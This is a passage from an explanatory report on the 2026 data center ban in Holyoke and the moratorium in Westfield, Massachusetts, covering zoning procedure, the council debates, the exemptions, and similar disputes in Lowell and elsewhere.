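# Data center restrictions in Holyoke and Westfield, Massachusetts, in 2026

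## The two cities, their votes and the background

On June 16, 2026, the City Council of Holyoke, in western Massachusetts, voted 9–4 to ban new data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that run online services and artificial intelligence (AI). Two days later the council of neighboring Westfield voted unanimously for a one-year halt, which it confirmed on July 6, again without a dissenting vote. Holyoke had one project before it, a fairly small data center that a Boston developer, Chestnut River Power and Infrastructure, hoped to put in an empty paper mill. Westfield also had one, a campus of ten data center buildings. Servistar Realties had held a city permit for the campus since 2021, and the halt did not cancel it.

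Holyoke voted in June to ban future data centers, and The Reminder's *Holyoke bans future data center developments* (2026) reported the vote the next day. Holyoke's mayor, Joshua Garcia, signed the ban a few days later, according to The Shoestring's *Ban! Ban! Ban!* (2026). Westfield's mayor, Michael McCabe, reportedly signed that city's halt on July 7. Because Westfield's decision became final in July, news reports from that month tend to cover the two cities' decisions together, as WAMC's *Pioneer Valley communities continue to rally against data centers* (2026) did the week after the Westfield vote.

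### Data centers and their demand for power

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power supply and cooling. Companies have run them for decades for email, bank records, video and the cloud, which is rented storage and computing. New England News Collaborative's *Opposition to data centers grows in Mass. cities and towns* (2026) attributed the recent jump in demand to both cloud computing and AI.

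Of the two, AI uses more electricity. To train a large model, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips close to full power for weeks or months, and every answer the finished model gives takes more computing. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, so the building also needs heavy cooling, which uses more electricity and often water. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use 12 percent by 2028, The Shoestring reported. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, cited a slower projection from the Pew Research Center, in which data centers' power consumption could double by 2030.

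Little of this was on people's minds when Servistar's developers came to Westfield in May 2021. Some people in the city wondered whether the buildings were for mining cryptocurrency, according to The Shoestring's *AI Hallucination?* (2025).

Developers describe a data center's size in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. The figure is normally the maximum rate at which the facility can draw electricity. A 20 MW facility running at full power uses 20 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour, or about 175,000 megawatt-hours if it runs that way all year.

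The comparable figure for a city is its peak demand, the most power it draws at any moment in a given period. Holyoke's is about 75 MW, so Chestnut River's 20 MW would have equaled a little over a quarter of it. The project's share of the electricity Holyoke uses in a year would probably have been larger, because a city's demand falls at night and in mild weather, while a data center runs around the clock.

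In a statement that appeared in Athol Daily News' *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (2026), Mayor Garcia put the project at 21 MW and compared it with campuses elsewhere that draw a gigawatt (1,000 MW). The project was small for the industry but large for Holyoke. Servistar's campus would have been large by either measure. The Shoestring estimated that it would draw four to five times as much power as all of Westfield, where demand peaks at 85 MW.

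### Holyoke and Westfield

Holyoke had about 38,000 residents at the 2020 census. Investors laid it out in the late 1840s as a mill town beside a dam on the Connecticut River, with canals that carried water to rows of mills. The mills made so much paper that Holyoke was nicknamed Paper City. Most of the mills have since closed, and the city has old industrial buildings to fill, including the former Hampden Papers complex on Water Street that Chestnut River wanted. The dam and canals still produce hydroelectric power.

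Holyoke already had a data center. The Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities use for research, opened there in 2012.

Westfield, just west of Holyoke, is slightly larger, with about 41,000 people. It once made buggy whips and bicycles, and it has open land, which Holyoke lacks. BusinessWest's *Exercise Caution with Data Centers* described the Servistar site, in the city's north end, as mostly forest. The site sits above the Barnes Aquifer, a body of groundwater that feeds some of the city's wells. Westfield relies heavily on wells for its drinking water, and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, have already contaminated the supply. The aquifer came up as early as 2021, when the Planning Board questioned Servistar about diesel tanks and fire-suppression chemicals, The Westfield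 News reported.

Holyoke and Westfield each own their electric utility, Holyoke Gas & Electric and Westfield Gas & Electric. Most people in Massachusetts buy their power at high prices from investor-owned companies such as Eversource. *Bracing for the data center boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that commercial customers in the state pay 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a national average of 15, and calls Massachusetts an unlikely place for the very largest data centers because power and land are expensive. BusinessWest singled out Westfield and Holyoke as cities with comparatively cheap power, which helps explain why developers looked there. Each city government decides through zoning whether a data center may open and also owns the utility that would deal with it.

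### How a Massachusetts city changes its zoning

Both councils acted through zoning, the local law that divides a city into districts and lists the uses it permits in each. *Section 5* of the state Zoning Act, a law of the Massachusetts General Court (the legislature), sets the procedure for changing zoning.

A proposal can come from the council, the planning board, an affected landowner or ten registered voters, among others. The council has 14 days to send it to the planning board, an appointed or elected body that reviews land use. The planning board must hold a public hearing, and so must the council or a council committee, but they can hold one jointly. The council then waits for the planning board's recommendation, or for 21 days after the hearing if none comes. It must vote within 90 days after its own hearing or start the hearings again.

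Adopting a zoning amendment takes two-thirds of all council members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The law lets a simple majority pass several kinds of amendment, most of which make housing easier to build, but a rule on data centers is not among them. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Housing and Economic Development's *Voting Threshold Guidance* (2021) gives the same general rule and adds that the Zoning Act covers every city and town except Boston.

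The ban needed two-thirds of Holyoke's thirteen-member council, or nine votes, and got exactly nine, which WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban* (2026) describes as "just enough votes." With one fewer, it would have failed, and the council might have had to wait two years to take it up again. The statute bars a council from reconsidering a rejected zoning proposal for that long unless the planning board's final report recommends adoption. The council voted 63 days after the last hearing closed on April 14, which is within the statute's 90-day limit if the limit runs from that date.

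In a city, a zoning change takes effect once the council passes it and the mayor signs it, unless the city's charter or ordinances provide otherwise. The city clerk then sends a copy to the state attorney general. The attorney general reviews towns' zoning by-laws and can strike them down, but Holyoke is a city, so its council president, Tessa Murphy-Romboletti, was right to tell reporters that the ban did not need the attorney general's approval. The ban can still be challenged in court.

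Westfield moved much faster. Its Planning Board held a hearing on June 16 and recommended the halt, which allowed the council to hold its own hearing and first vote on June 18, according to The Reminder's *Westfield council supports moratorium to halt new data centers* (2026). The council voted again on July 6 because its practice is to hold two readings, though the state statute requires only one vote. The City of Westfield's *Zone Change Procedure* otherwise follows state law closely, but it has a stricter rule on protests, which a unanimous council would still satisfy. If the owners of 20 percent of the affected land file a written protest, the city's code requires a three-fourths vote, whereas the statute requires protests from the owners of half the land and keeps the threshold at two-thirds.

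### Bans, moratoriums and caps

A ban is a zoning rule with no end date that forbids new data centers. Holyoke's council created its ban through three zoning changes. It defined a data center by its servers, storage and networking equipment. It removed data storage from the definition of a warehouse, which had allowed data centers to qualify as warehouses. It also prohibited data centers in every district. The definition does not mention AI, so the ban could also apply to a building that houses ordinary cloud storage, although newspapers called it a ban on AI data centers.

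The ban has no end date, but a later council could undo it by the same two-thirds vote. Meg Magrath-Smith, the councilor who chairs the committee that handled it, told WAMC that the idea was to ban first, study the issue and then perhaps write a narrower rule.

A moratorium is a temporary halt, meant to give a city time to write rules. Most run six to twelve months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory of such measures. Westfield's runs 365 days. Lowell, a city northwest of Boston, adopted the first in Massachusetts on March 10, 2026, for one year with an option to add 180 days, according to BINJ's *Can Massachusetts Avoid Data Center Distress Seen In Other States?* The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for local governments, notes that a moratorium can become a ban once the study period ends.

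A cap allows data centers below a set size or power draw and forbids the rest. Groton, Connecticut, set its cap at 12,500 square feet. In the spring of 2026, Mansfield, a town in eastern Massachusetts, set limits on power draw and other features so strict that the press called them a near-total ban.

Holyoke's ordinance bans new data centers of any size. It exempts the university computing center by name and permits it up to 12 MW. The Reminder and The Shoestring both tie the 12 MW figure to that center, but Athol Daily News described the measure as a prohibition on AI data centers above 12 MW.

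### Chronology

The dispute began well before the two votes and has continued since. Servistar's 2021 approval was a special permit, which a local board grants case by case for a use that the zoning code does not automatically allow, and which lapses if the holder does not use it in time. Westfield's Planning Board refused to extend the permit (Porter, 2026, *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*), and Servistar appealed to the Land Court (Porter, 2026, *Servistar files Land Court appeal of denial of permit extension*). The City Council approved a data center moratorium in July (The Reminder, 2026, *Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium*). At the state level, a Senate bill included terms for data centers (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *As AI boom reaches Massachusetts*), and Governor Maura Healey set conditions, first in a policy statement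 and then in Executive Order 658.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Developers bring the Servistar proposal to Westfield | The Shoestring |
| October 19, 2021 | Westfield's Planning Board unanimously approves Servistar's special permit | The Westfield News |
| November 2024 | Massachusetts introduces a sales tax exemption for large data centers | BINJ |
| End of 2024 (2025 in a later account) | The state dissolves Servistar's company over missing annual reports | The Shoestring |
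| January 20, 2026 | Sponsors file Holyoke's zoning amendment | The Reminder |
| March 10, 2026 | Lowell adopts the state's first data center moratorium | BINJ |
| June 2, 2026 | Holyoke's council returns the amendment to committee | The Reminder |
| June 16, 2026 | Holyoke's council passes the ban, 9–4 | The Reminder |
| June 18, 2026 | Westfield's council passes its moratorium on first reading | The Reminder |
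| June 25, 2026 | Governor Healey issues expectations for data centers and pauses tax exemption applications | WAMC |
| June–July 2026 | The state Senate passes its bill, 32–8 | Daily Hampshire Gazette |
| July 6, 2026 | Westfield's council gives the moratorium final approval | The Reminder |
| September 8, 2026 | Governor Healey sets conditions for state permits | Executive Order 658 |
| October 2026 | Westfield's Planning Board refuses Servistar a three-year extension | Porter |
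| October 19, 2026 | Servistar's special permit reaches its lapse date | The Reminder |
| November 4, 2026 | Servistar appeals the refusal to the Land Court | Porter |

### Restrictions elsewhere

Elsewhere in the region, Greenfield and Easthampton had moratoriums by early November and the small town of Shutesbury had a ban, according to Cammalleri's *Northampton data center moratorium* (2026). Northampton's council then voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium, WHMP's *Northampton is putting the brakes on AI data centers* (2026) reported.

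Elsewhere, Seattle had paused new data centers for a year on June 9, according to TechRadar's *'It doesn't benefit us'* (2026). On the day of Holyoke's vote, San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban them, according to *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* (Ma, 2026). The National League of Cities found at least 76 local attempts at bans or moratoriums, most of them successful, but Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) described that count as likely too low. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* put the number above 300.

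## The case for a ban: Holyoke

On January 20, 2026, eight of Holyoke's thirteen councilors filed the order that became the ban. In a single sentence, they asked for a definition of "data center" in the zoning ordinance and a statement that the use was "not allowable in any zoning district in the city," according to the agenda in Holyoke Media's *City Council 1/20/2026* (2026). Mimi Panitch, an at-large councilor, was listed first. The other sponsors were Juan Anderson-Burgos, Patti Devine, Meg Magrath-Smith, Richard Purcell, Israel Rivera, Jenny Rivera and Anne Thalheimer.

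Chestnut River had been in touch with Holyoke's utility since December, according to records that The Shoestring obtained, but many residents first learned of the company's project in May. The Shoestring reports that the ban was also introduced in May, which would make it look like a response to the project, but the agenda shows that the order dates from January. It is unclear whether any of the sponsors knew about the project then.

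### From the first order to the vote

The council sent the order to its Ordinance Committee, which Magrath-Smith chairs. The first public hearing was probably on February 24, the date in Holyoke Media's *Ordinance Committee 2/24/2026* (2026), although the Reminder gives February 4. The agenda in Holyoke Media's *Ordinance Committee 3/4/2026* (2026) shows that the hearing had been continued from February 24 to April 14. After the hearing closed, the committee recommended that the full council adopt the order, according to Holyoke Media's *City Council 6/2/2026* (2026).

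The Water Street project was public by June 2, when the council took up the recommendation, and the debate ran long. The councilors sent the order back to committee. Some wanted to know how the language would affect data centers already operating in the city, and some wanted to reconsider a moratorium, according to The Reminder's *Proposed Holyoke Data Center causes heated debate* (2026). Panitch, the lead sponsor, wanted more people to have a chance to speak. Purcell and Thalheimer argued against data centers altogether. Council President Tessa Murphy-Romboletti thought an outright ban seemed drastic.

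On June 11 residents rallied outside City Hall, and the committee then talked for more than two hours. News reports differ on what it decided. WAMC's *Holyoke councilors mull data center ban as developer seeks former complex* reported that the committee advanced an amended ordinance 4–1, with only Linda Vacon of Ward 5 opposed, and that its members appeared largely in favor of a two-year pause. The Reminder reported that the committee passed the ban language and that a motion for a two-year moratorium failed 3–2, but that the moratorium text still went to the full council.

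The two counts are compatible if they were for different motions, with members voting 4–1 to send the ordinance on and 3–2 against the pause. WAMC's impression of the members' mood is harder to reconcile with the 3–2 vote. The Reminder describes the motions more specifically, so the 4–1 vote was probably not for a pause, although WAMC's story alone might suggest that it was.

More than two dozen residents signed up to speak at the June 16 council meeting, Munford (2026) reported in *Council advances data center ban after heated debate* for The Republican, the Springfield newspaper. After hours of comment and debate, the ban passed 9–4. All eight January sponsors voted for it, and Nicole Maisonet cast the ninth vote it needed. Murphy-Romboletti, Vacon, Howard Greaney and Michael Sullivan voted no.

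The council could still have chosen a two-year pause that night, but it did not, mainly because the ban's supporters did not want one. Most of them had made clear that they would not settle for two years, according to Athol Daily News, which named Israel Rivera and Thalheimer in particular. They also had little reason to bargain once they had nine votes. A moratorium in the zoning ordinance would also have needed nine votes, so the four councilors who opposed the ban would have needed five of its supporters to pass one. If most of the nine would have refused, a moratorium could not have passed.

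Mayor Joshua Garcia had publicly defended the Chestnut River project, but he signed the ordinance rather than veto it. In a social media post that The Shoestring quoted, he wrote that whatever people thought of the outcome, "I appreciate seeing democracy work."

### What the ordinance forbids

The council struck the phrase "including the storage of data and digital information" from the definition of a warehouse. That removed one way to get a data center permitted, but a developer might still have argued that servers belonged under another use, such as an office or a laboratory. The new definition, marked "no" in the table of permitted uses, is meant to prevent that.

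The definition, which The Reminder printed in full, sets no minimum floor area or power draw, so a literal reading might cover a hospital or an office building with a large server room. The ban would be unlikely to affect such server rooms, though, because zoning law usually treats them as part of a building's main use.

Holyoke's ban almost certainly covers future data centers of any size. An account in Athol Daily News, by a Daily Hampshire Gazette reporter, said the ban began only above 12 MW, which would still let a company open a 10 MW commercial data center. But The Reminder, working through the text section by section, found the 12 MW figure in Section 3, the exemption for the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center. Munford also attached the figure to the computing center. NEPM's *Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium* described a ban on all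 future data centers with an exemption for the existing one, and the order of January 20 contained no threshold. The Gazette's reporter most likely mistook the limit on the exempted center for a limit on the ban.

### The computing center that may stay

The exemption was a late addition. The January order did not mention the computing center, and councilors raised the question of existing facilities only when they sent the order back on June 2.

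The center, on Bigelow Street, also does AI work. A recent $31 million expansion added specialized AI chips, and the center told The Shoestring that the chips used half a megawatt. At least on its face, the ordinance limits AI computing in Holyoke to this one nonprofit building, with a cap on its power.

The center has equipment to handle 15 MW, 3 MW more than the ordinance allows. A spokesperson told The Shoestring that its current usage was "well below 15," which does not necessarily mean it is below 12. If the universities wanted to use the full capacity, they would presumably have to ask the council to change the zoning again. Panitch expects the city to scrutinize any expansion, according to Holyoke Media's *Explaining the Data Center Ban with Mimi Panitch* (2026), an interview recorded two days after the vote.

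### The argument for a ban

Israel Rivera's argument centered on the Flats, the lower ward beside the canals where the Water Street mill stands. He told the council that people there already carried "a significant burden" of Holyoke's industrial activity, and he pointed to their asthma rates, WAMC reported. At the committee meeting on June 11, he had said that he was fighting for the residents of the Flats. Jessica Montagna, who spoke during public comment, called Holyoke an environmental justice community, a term Massachusetts applies based on income, race and English proficiency. She also asked what the city, which already has many empty paper mills, would look like after the data center boom collapsed.

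This is a good argument for keeping a data center out of the Flats, but a weaker one for banning data centers from every district, including any where few people live nearby. The ordinance also does not remove existing industry from the Flats or stop another industrial user from taking over the same mill.

Other supporters pointed to how much was still unknown. Iris Espada, a resident who addressed the council in Spanish and said she was speaking for the city's Latino majority, asked it to pass the ban, take its time and investigate. "Don't make us into guinea pigs," she said, according to The Shoestring. Susan Van Pelt, another resident, did not trust the companies' figures and said in a statement to The Reminder that developers around the country had claimed one thing and delivered another. Arianna Ketchakev, a robotics engineer who grew up in Holyoke, told Athol Daily News that developers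 have the resources to shape what the public hears and residents do not, especially in a city where many people's first language is not English. William Peek, who was moving to Holyoke from Amherst, feared that small data centers would give larger ones a foothold.

Panitch made the most careful case for the ban. In her Holyoke Media interview, she allowed that data centers can be valuable to cities and that the university center has caused no significant trouble, but she worried that Holyoke had become attractive to commercial data centers before it had any rules for them. Other businesses in the city need permits and have to follow safety protocols, while a data center that came in as a warehouse might have faced few conditions written with data centers in mind. On this view, the ban is a stopgap that the city should replace once it has rules for data centers.

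Purcell went further. He said on June 2 that Holyoke had become a "green community" in 2010, under a state program for municipalities that commit to using less energy, and that a data center would ruin that. He said it would take the city's electricity and water, make noise, and change Holyoke's character. His objection would seem to also apply to the university computing center, which opened in 2012, but he voted for an ordinance that protects it.

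Anderson-Burgos cited public health and the national backlash against data centers as his reasons. "I don't know how anyone has the heart to not support its community," he told his colleagues at the meeting, according to WAMC.

Thalheimer, whose Ward 3 constituents had been calling for a ban, treated the vote as a matter of representing residents. If the council left the meeting without protecting the city, she said, "we are derelict in our jobs." She also pointed to the sign in the council chamber that reads "Makers of Law, Makers of History" and urged her colleagues to act on it. She based her view of what residents wanted on what she had been hearing from them, and at least 100 people had rallied outside City Hall. People who come to a rally are not a representative sample of a city of 38,000, but councilors rarely see a crowd that size over a zoning definition, and it is not surprising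 that it moved them.

### The objections

Vacon objected to the way the council had gone about it. "How we do things matters," she said on June 16, and she complained of "things happening in the back" that surfaced only later. The Reminder reported her saying that the committee had never asked for the two-year moratorium text that Magrath-Smith supplied, and that its members saw it only a couple of hours before they met on June 11. She said this broke the city's rules.

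If she was right about the rules, the fault lay in the option that the council dropped. The proposal to ban data centers had been on public agendas since January and had gone through a two-session hearing. That answers much of the complaint but not all of it, because the January order did not mention warehouses or the university center, and the hearing had closed in April, before most residents had heard of Chestnut River. Panitch herself had suggested on June 2 that people should get another public hearing. Chestnut River's co-managing director, Benjamin Marshall, later told NEPM that the company had not had "enough chance" to explain how its project differed from the giant campuses elsewhere, though he also said it had no plans to fight the city.

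Vacon also told the committee that Holyoke already had a data center, which the council could use as a case study in how one can run with minimal impact. Nobody on the other side seems to have disputed the center's record, which covers fourteen years and is the best local evidence there is. But Chestnut River wanted 20 MW, two-thirds more than the center may draw, and it would have run a commercial business rather than a research facility. Even some officials did not know the center well. The Reminder's *Data center committee proposal sent to Holyoke City Council* (2026) reported that Jeff Horan, who chairs the city's Conservation Commission, said two weeks after the ban that he was not sure how much the center used and would be interested to find out.

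Murphy-Romboletti objected to the ban itself. In a Facebook post before the vote, she wrote that she had "strong reservations" about permanently banning any industry "without a defined timeframe" and a commitment to write proper regulations. She wrote that her position had never been that Holyoke should welcome massive data centers without restrictions. She also thought a moratorium would be safer in court. The city's law department had pointed out that the attorney general's office approved another community's data center moratorium because it was limited in scope and duration.

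Her opponents agreed with more of this than the vote suggests. Panitch wanted regulations to replace the ban. Magrath-Smith told WAMC on June 11 that the city would form a committee to study the issue and that she wanted "a really clear permitting process" before any project came in. Both voted for the ban five days later. Thalheimer replied that the council could not go home without protecting the city. That argument is less persuasive against Murphy-Romboletti than it sounds, because a two-year moratorium would also have protected the city during those two years.

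The main difference between a moratorium and a ban is what happens if the council never writes the rules. When a moratorium expires, data centers become legal again on the old terms unless nine councilors have agreed on new ones, and any five can prevent that agreement. Under a ban, data centers stay illegal until nine councilors agree to allow them, so any five can keep them out. Someone who expects the council to write the rules on time has little reason to prefer the ban. Someone who doubts that, or who thinks a bad data center would be much harder to undo than a missed one, has good reason to prefer it. Because a ban has no deadline, Murphy-Romboletti worries that the council may find it easy to leave a temporary measure in place for good.

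### The Lincoln Laboratory supercomputer

Holyoke has another data center besides the university center. Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), keeps a supercomputer in two windowless steel pods behind barbed wire, between an electrical substation and the Connecticut River. MIT calls it one of the most powerful run by an American university. The Shoestring pointed out that the ordinance does not mention the supercomputer, which is on a separate site from the Bigelow Street building.

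The omission may well have been an oversight. A representative of the mayor's office did not know the site existed until The Shoestring's reporter showed it to him on Google Maps. Lincoln Laboratory did not respond to the reporter's questions, and a spokesperson for the university center had no information about the supercomputer. Holyoke Gas & Electric refused a request for records about it, and The Shoestring has appealed the refusal to the state.

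The ban probably does not force the supercomputer to close. Massachusetts law generally lets a use continue if it was lawful before the zoning changed, and Panitch has said that existing facilities may carry on. That protection does not usually cover a substantial enlargement, however, and Lincoln Laboratory lacks the express permission that the university center received. If the laboratory wanted to add a third pod, or perhaps just to install much more powerful machines in the two it has, someone in city government would have to decide whether that amounted to a new data center, and the ordinance does not clearly resolve this. The council could settle the question by naming the site in an amendment, as it did for Bigelow Street, but it would first need to find out how much power the supercomputer draws.

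### The study committee

On the night of the ban, Murphy-Romboletti and Magrath-Smith, who had just voted on opposite sides, jointly filed an order for a temporary committee to study data centers. The committee would examine issues including energy demand, water use, environmental effects and the local economy, Munford reported. It would then recommend zoning and permitting requirements to the council and expire on June 30, 2027. The council sent the proposal to the Ordinance Committee for more discussion.

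The Ordinance Committee discussed the proposal for nearly two hours on June 30, with ten councilors taking part. Much of the discussion was about who should sit on the new body. The original order had seats for the gas and electric utility, the water works, the university computing center and several city boards, along with one resident and one councilor. Van Pelt asked for a Board of Health member, more residents and a bigger role for the full council in appointments. The revised version provided for seven community members and a health representative, and dropped the councilor's seat. Horan said the council had been wise to ban data centers but that they might still make sense for Holyoke, and he wanted someone to determine whether they did.

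Two weeks later Magrath-Smith was still trying to get the committee started. It was not meant to undermine the ban, according to WAMC's *Pioneer Valley communities rally against data centers* (2026). Garnet (2026) reported in *City Council approves ad hoc committee to study data center development* that the council approved the committee on October 20, four months after the two councilors had proposed it. If the council kept the original end date, the committee has a little over eight months for work that its sponsors had given more than a year. The delay slightly supports those who doubted that the city would write rules quickly. The ban remained in place, and in early November Cammalleri still listed Holyoke among the communities with one.

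The committee's work could lead to a cap, since its task includes zoning recommendations. A limit on size or power draw would be an obvious option because the council has already written one for the university center. A general cap of 12 MW would make the Gazette's description of the ordinance accurate, and it would still exclude a project the size of Chestnut River's. The committee can only make recommendations, so a cap would require another zoning amendment, with another hearing and another nine votes.

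A cap could conceivably get the nine votes it needs. Murphy-Romboletti would probably accept one, and the other three councilors who opposed the ban might. Panitch and Magrath-Smith, who have both said they eventually want rules, could bring the total to six. The other three votes would have to come from the ban's seven remaining supporters, including Thalheimer, Purcell and Israel Rivera, who gave no sign in June of wanting data centers on any terms.

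## The case for a pause: Westfield and other communities

Holyoke's councilors argued for weeks over whether to ban data centers or pause them. Westfield's council settled on a pause early, and neither the council nor the Planning Board was ever divided over it. The pause was easy to support because it bound the city for only a year and did not affect Servistar's permit.

A few months earlier, Westfield had paused battery energy storage systems, the large banks of batteries that store electricity for the grid. In February, City Planner Jay Vinskey described that measure as just a moratorium to allow time for regulations, according to the City of Westfield's *Planning Board Minutes* (2026). Karen Fanion, the councilor in charge of the battery ordinance, co-sponsored the data center moratorium. The battery pause was still in force in June, so a data center application could not have included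 battery storage.

### What Westfield adopted

Kristen Mello, an at-large councilor who chairs the Natural Resources Committee, wrote the first draft of the moratorium and then worked on it with the city's Law Department and planner. She explained that a moratorium must set a specific time frame and state exactly why the council needs the time and how it will use it. She proposed a one-year moratorium that could be extended only if public health was in danger, according to The Reminder's *Velis* (2026). Her draft used the state's definition of a data center.

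Mello probably meant the definition in the state's tax exemption program, whose final regulations had come out in March. That program is for large facilities, so if the ordinance also adopted its size requirements, the moratorium might not cover a small data center. Nothing she said suggests that she wanted to leave small ones out.

If the ordinance's 365 days began when the mayor signed it, reportedly on July 7, they will end on July 7, 2027.

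### Mello's argument

Mello argued for a pause mainly on the grounds that the city knew too little about data centers. At the Planning Board hearing on June 16, she listed questions for her committee, including where Westfield could allow data centers without harming public health, drinking water or air quality, and what conditions could limit the harm. She wanted twelve months to consult specialists on the city's aquifer, air currents and air pollution. The Reminder reported that scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had agreed to answer questions, and Mello told The Shoestring that the city would also work with Harvard researchers.

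She told the board that Westfield residents suffer more when the air is polluted because the city sits in a bowl surrounded by mountains. Her slides covered residents' asthma rates and PFAS levels, both of which she said were above the state average. "Our population has been exposed to toxins," she said. "They deserve our protection."

This is a good argument for studying data centers before zoning for them, but a year of study may not be able to answer Mello's question. She asked where a data center could go "where it isn't going to affect the air and the water," and few industrial buildings would pass that test. If pollution collects in the bowl, it does so from every site there. That is a reason for strict conditions or even a ban, but it may not be much of a reason to prefer one district to another. The aquifer is a better subject for the study because it lies under only parts of the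 city.

Mello said that if no site proved safe, the findings would go to the Board of Health, because neither the Planning Board nor the council was "allowed to ban anything." Holyoke's council banned data centers through zoning that same evening. The courts would have to decide whether Mello or Holyoke is right about the law, but her view helps explain why Westfield never seriously debated a ban. It also explains the moratorium's unusual extension terms. The Board of Health can extend it beyond twelve months if it finds that public health requires it, whereas several other communities let their councils vote for a single extension of up to 180 days.

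### Objections in Westfield

About a hundred people filled the council chamber on June 18, and when Council President John Beltrandi III asked for a show of hands, the vast majority supported the moratorium. Some of them thought it didn't go far enough. Resident Ann Mangold told The Shoestring she wanted "a 100% stop to data centers, period."

People who already oppose any data center in Westfield have little to gain from a study, and they have to worry about what happens when the one-year moratorium ends. But a ban would have had no more effect than the moratorium on the project that brought people to the meeting, because zoning ordinances cannot act retroactively, as Mello told the audience.

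Ray Frappier disagreed, asking whether people in the north end were once again keeping projects away from their homes, and when they would reimburse taxpayers south of the river for the lost revenue. State Senator John Velis, a Westfield Democrat, told The Shoestring that he was skeptical of data center moratoriums in general. By July he was somewhat more open to them, and he told WAMC that the local movement was sensible given how much the public had taken part.

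The council would not discuss the Servistar project. On Beltrandi's behalf, Mello asked speakers to address only whether the council should pass the moratorium, not data centers in general or any particular project. Officials had to repeat the instruction several times, and one resident told the council, "I don't know what you people are asking for." When Paul Corey, a Servistar partner, started to describe the project over some booing, Beltrandi stopped him, saying that if he let Corey speak in favor of data centers, he would have to let everyone else explain why they did not want one. Corey then asked whether the moratorium applied to the approved project, and Mello replied that an approved permit stays approved.

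The resident had a point, since Servistar's was the only project before the city and people had come to the hearing partly to talk about it. But the council had some reason for its rule. The Planning Board would soon have to decide whether to extend Servistar's permit, and if councilors had joined a crowd in attacking the company at a hearing, that might have helped the company in court. Mello passed around clipboards so that people could write down their questions. Councilor Daniel Knapik doubted that the council could consider these once it had closed the hearing. Mello and Fanion answered that the hearing was only about whether to have a moratorium, and that Mello's committee would take testimony on everything else.

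Residents could speak more freely before the final vote on July 6. Michael Roeder listed the steps that Servistar had not taken since 2021, such as buying property, according to The Reminder. Andy Montanaro asked the council to amend the moratorium to prohibit non-disclosure agreements between the city and developers while the rules were being written. The council seems to have passed the ordinance without his amendment.

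### Westfield since July

The work then went to Mello's committee, which is supposed to review the effects of data centers and develop a permanent zoning ordinance. After the vote, Mello spoke of "the mountain of work ahead." The local press covered the June and July votes closely but does not appear to have reported any study, hearing or draft zoning from the committee in the five months since. Council committees often work for months without press coverage, so this is only weak evidence that the work has stalled.

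The committee probably has to draft a permanent ordinance by about April 2027, well before the moratorium's end date, if the council is to finish before July. The council took about a month to pass the moratorium, which none of its members opposed. A permanent ordinance would need the same two hearings and two readings, and people would have much more to argue about.

The moratorium could now affect Servistar. In October the Planning Board unanimously refused to extend the company's permit, finding no good cause to do so, Porter reported. If Servistar loses its appeal, it would have to apply again, and the moratorium would presumably block a new application until it expires.

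### Lowell and the Markley data center

Lowell adopted its moratorium four months before Westfield did, and the company at the center of Lowell's dispute was already operating there. The Markley Group opened a 350,000-square-foot data center in South Lowell in 2015 with the help of a $77 million tax break, according to CommonWealth Beacon. The surrounding neighborhood is almost entirely residential, but *Lowell Politics* (2026), a local newsletter, notes that the site has been industrial since 1833, before any of the houses existed. Markley moved into a former spaghetti factory, whose floors were strong enough for servers because they were designed to hold tons of flour and water.

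Much of the dispute concerns diesel. Markley promises its customers uninterrupted service, so it keeps generators and several days of fuel on site, and it has to run the generators regularly to test them. Neighbors complained about noise, pollution and safety. Markley also bought more property in the neighborhood, and National Grid, the electric company, upgraded 199 utility poles to carry more power to Markley. The company asked the city for permission to store roughly 100,000 more gallons of diesel, then withdrew the request. According to *Lowell Politics*, Markley was slow to carry out some remedies it had committed to over the years, and this probably cost it some credibility with councilors.

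At the March 10 hearing, neighbors and environmentalists disagreed with union members, who credited Markley with advancing their careers. The company employs about 100 people at the site and expects to pay the city about $12 million in net taxes over 20 years. "Do I like the neighbors or do I like the union?" Councilor Rita Mercier asked before voting for the moratorium. It passed 10–0, with Dan Rourke abstaining because he is treasurer of a youth football league that receives money from Markley.

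Lowell's moratorium may be slightly shorter than the year reported in the news. *Massachusetts Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, lists it as 360 days, so it would end around March 5, 2027, unless two-thirds of the council agree to extend it. The moratorium covers both new data centers and expansions of existing ones. City staff must study the effects, draft zoning recommendations and consider requiring community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises payments or protections to the host community.

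*Lowell Politics* gives two reasons for the unanimous vote. Existing jobs seemed safe because the moratorium affected only further growth, and it would expire on its own if the council neglected the issue. The automatic expiration made Lowell councilors more comfortable voting for a moratorium, although in Holyoke it was a reason to distrust one.

The moratorium did not settle the dispute. WBUR (2026) reported in April that neighbors were working with a Yale environmental law clinic to challenge the state's earlier approvals of Markley's generators. They accused the company of "multiple sleights of hand" that made its emissions look lower than they were. By late July the fight had reached a "crisis point," according to the headline of *In one Mass. city, the fight over a data center* (Siegel, 2026), a story for the Boston public broadcaster GBH.

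In August a state judge temporarily blocked a Lowell data center's expansion, according to Law360's *Mass. Data Center's Expansion Paused For Now*. The data center was almost certainly Markley's. The judge found that opponents might well win by arguing that they had not had a full opportunity to be heard. The preliminary order did not decide the case.

By August, Lowell had been under a moratorium on expansions for five months, so it is odd that anyone needed a court order. The most likely explanation is that Markley's plans rested on approvals from before March. If so, Lowell's moratorium, like Westfield's, can stop new applications but not necessarily the project that first alarmed people.

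### Choices elsewhere in Massachusetts

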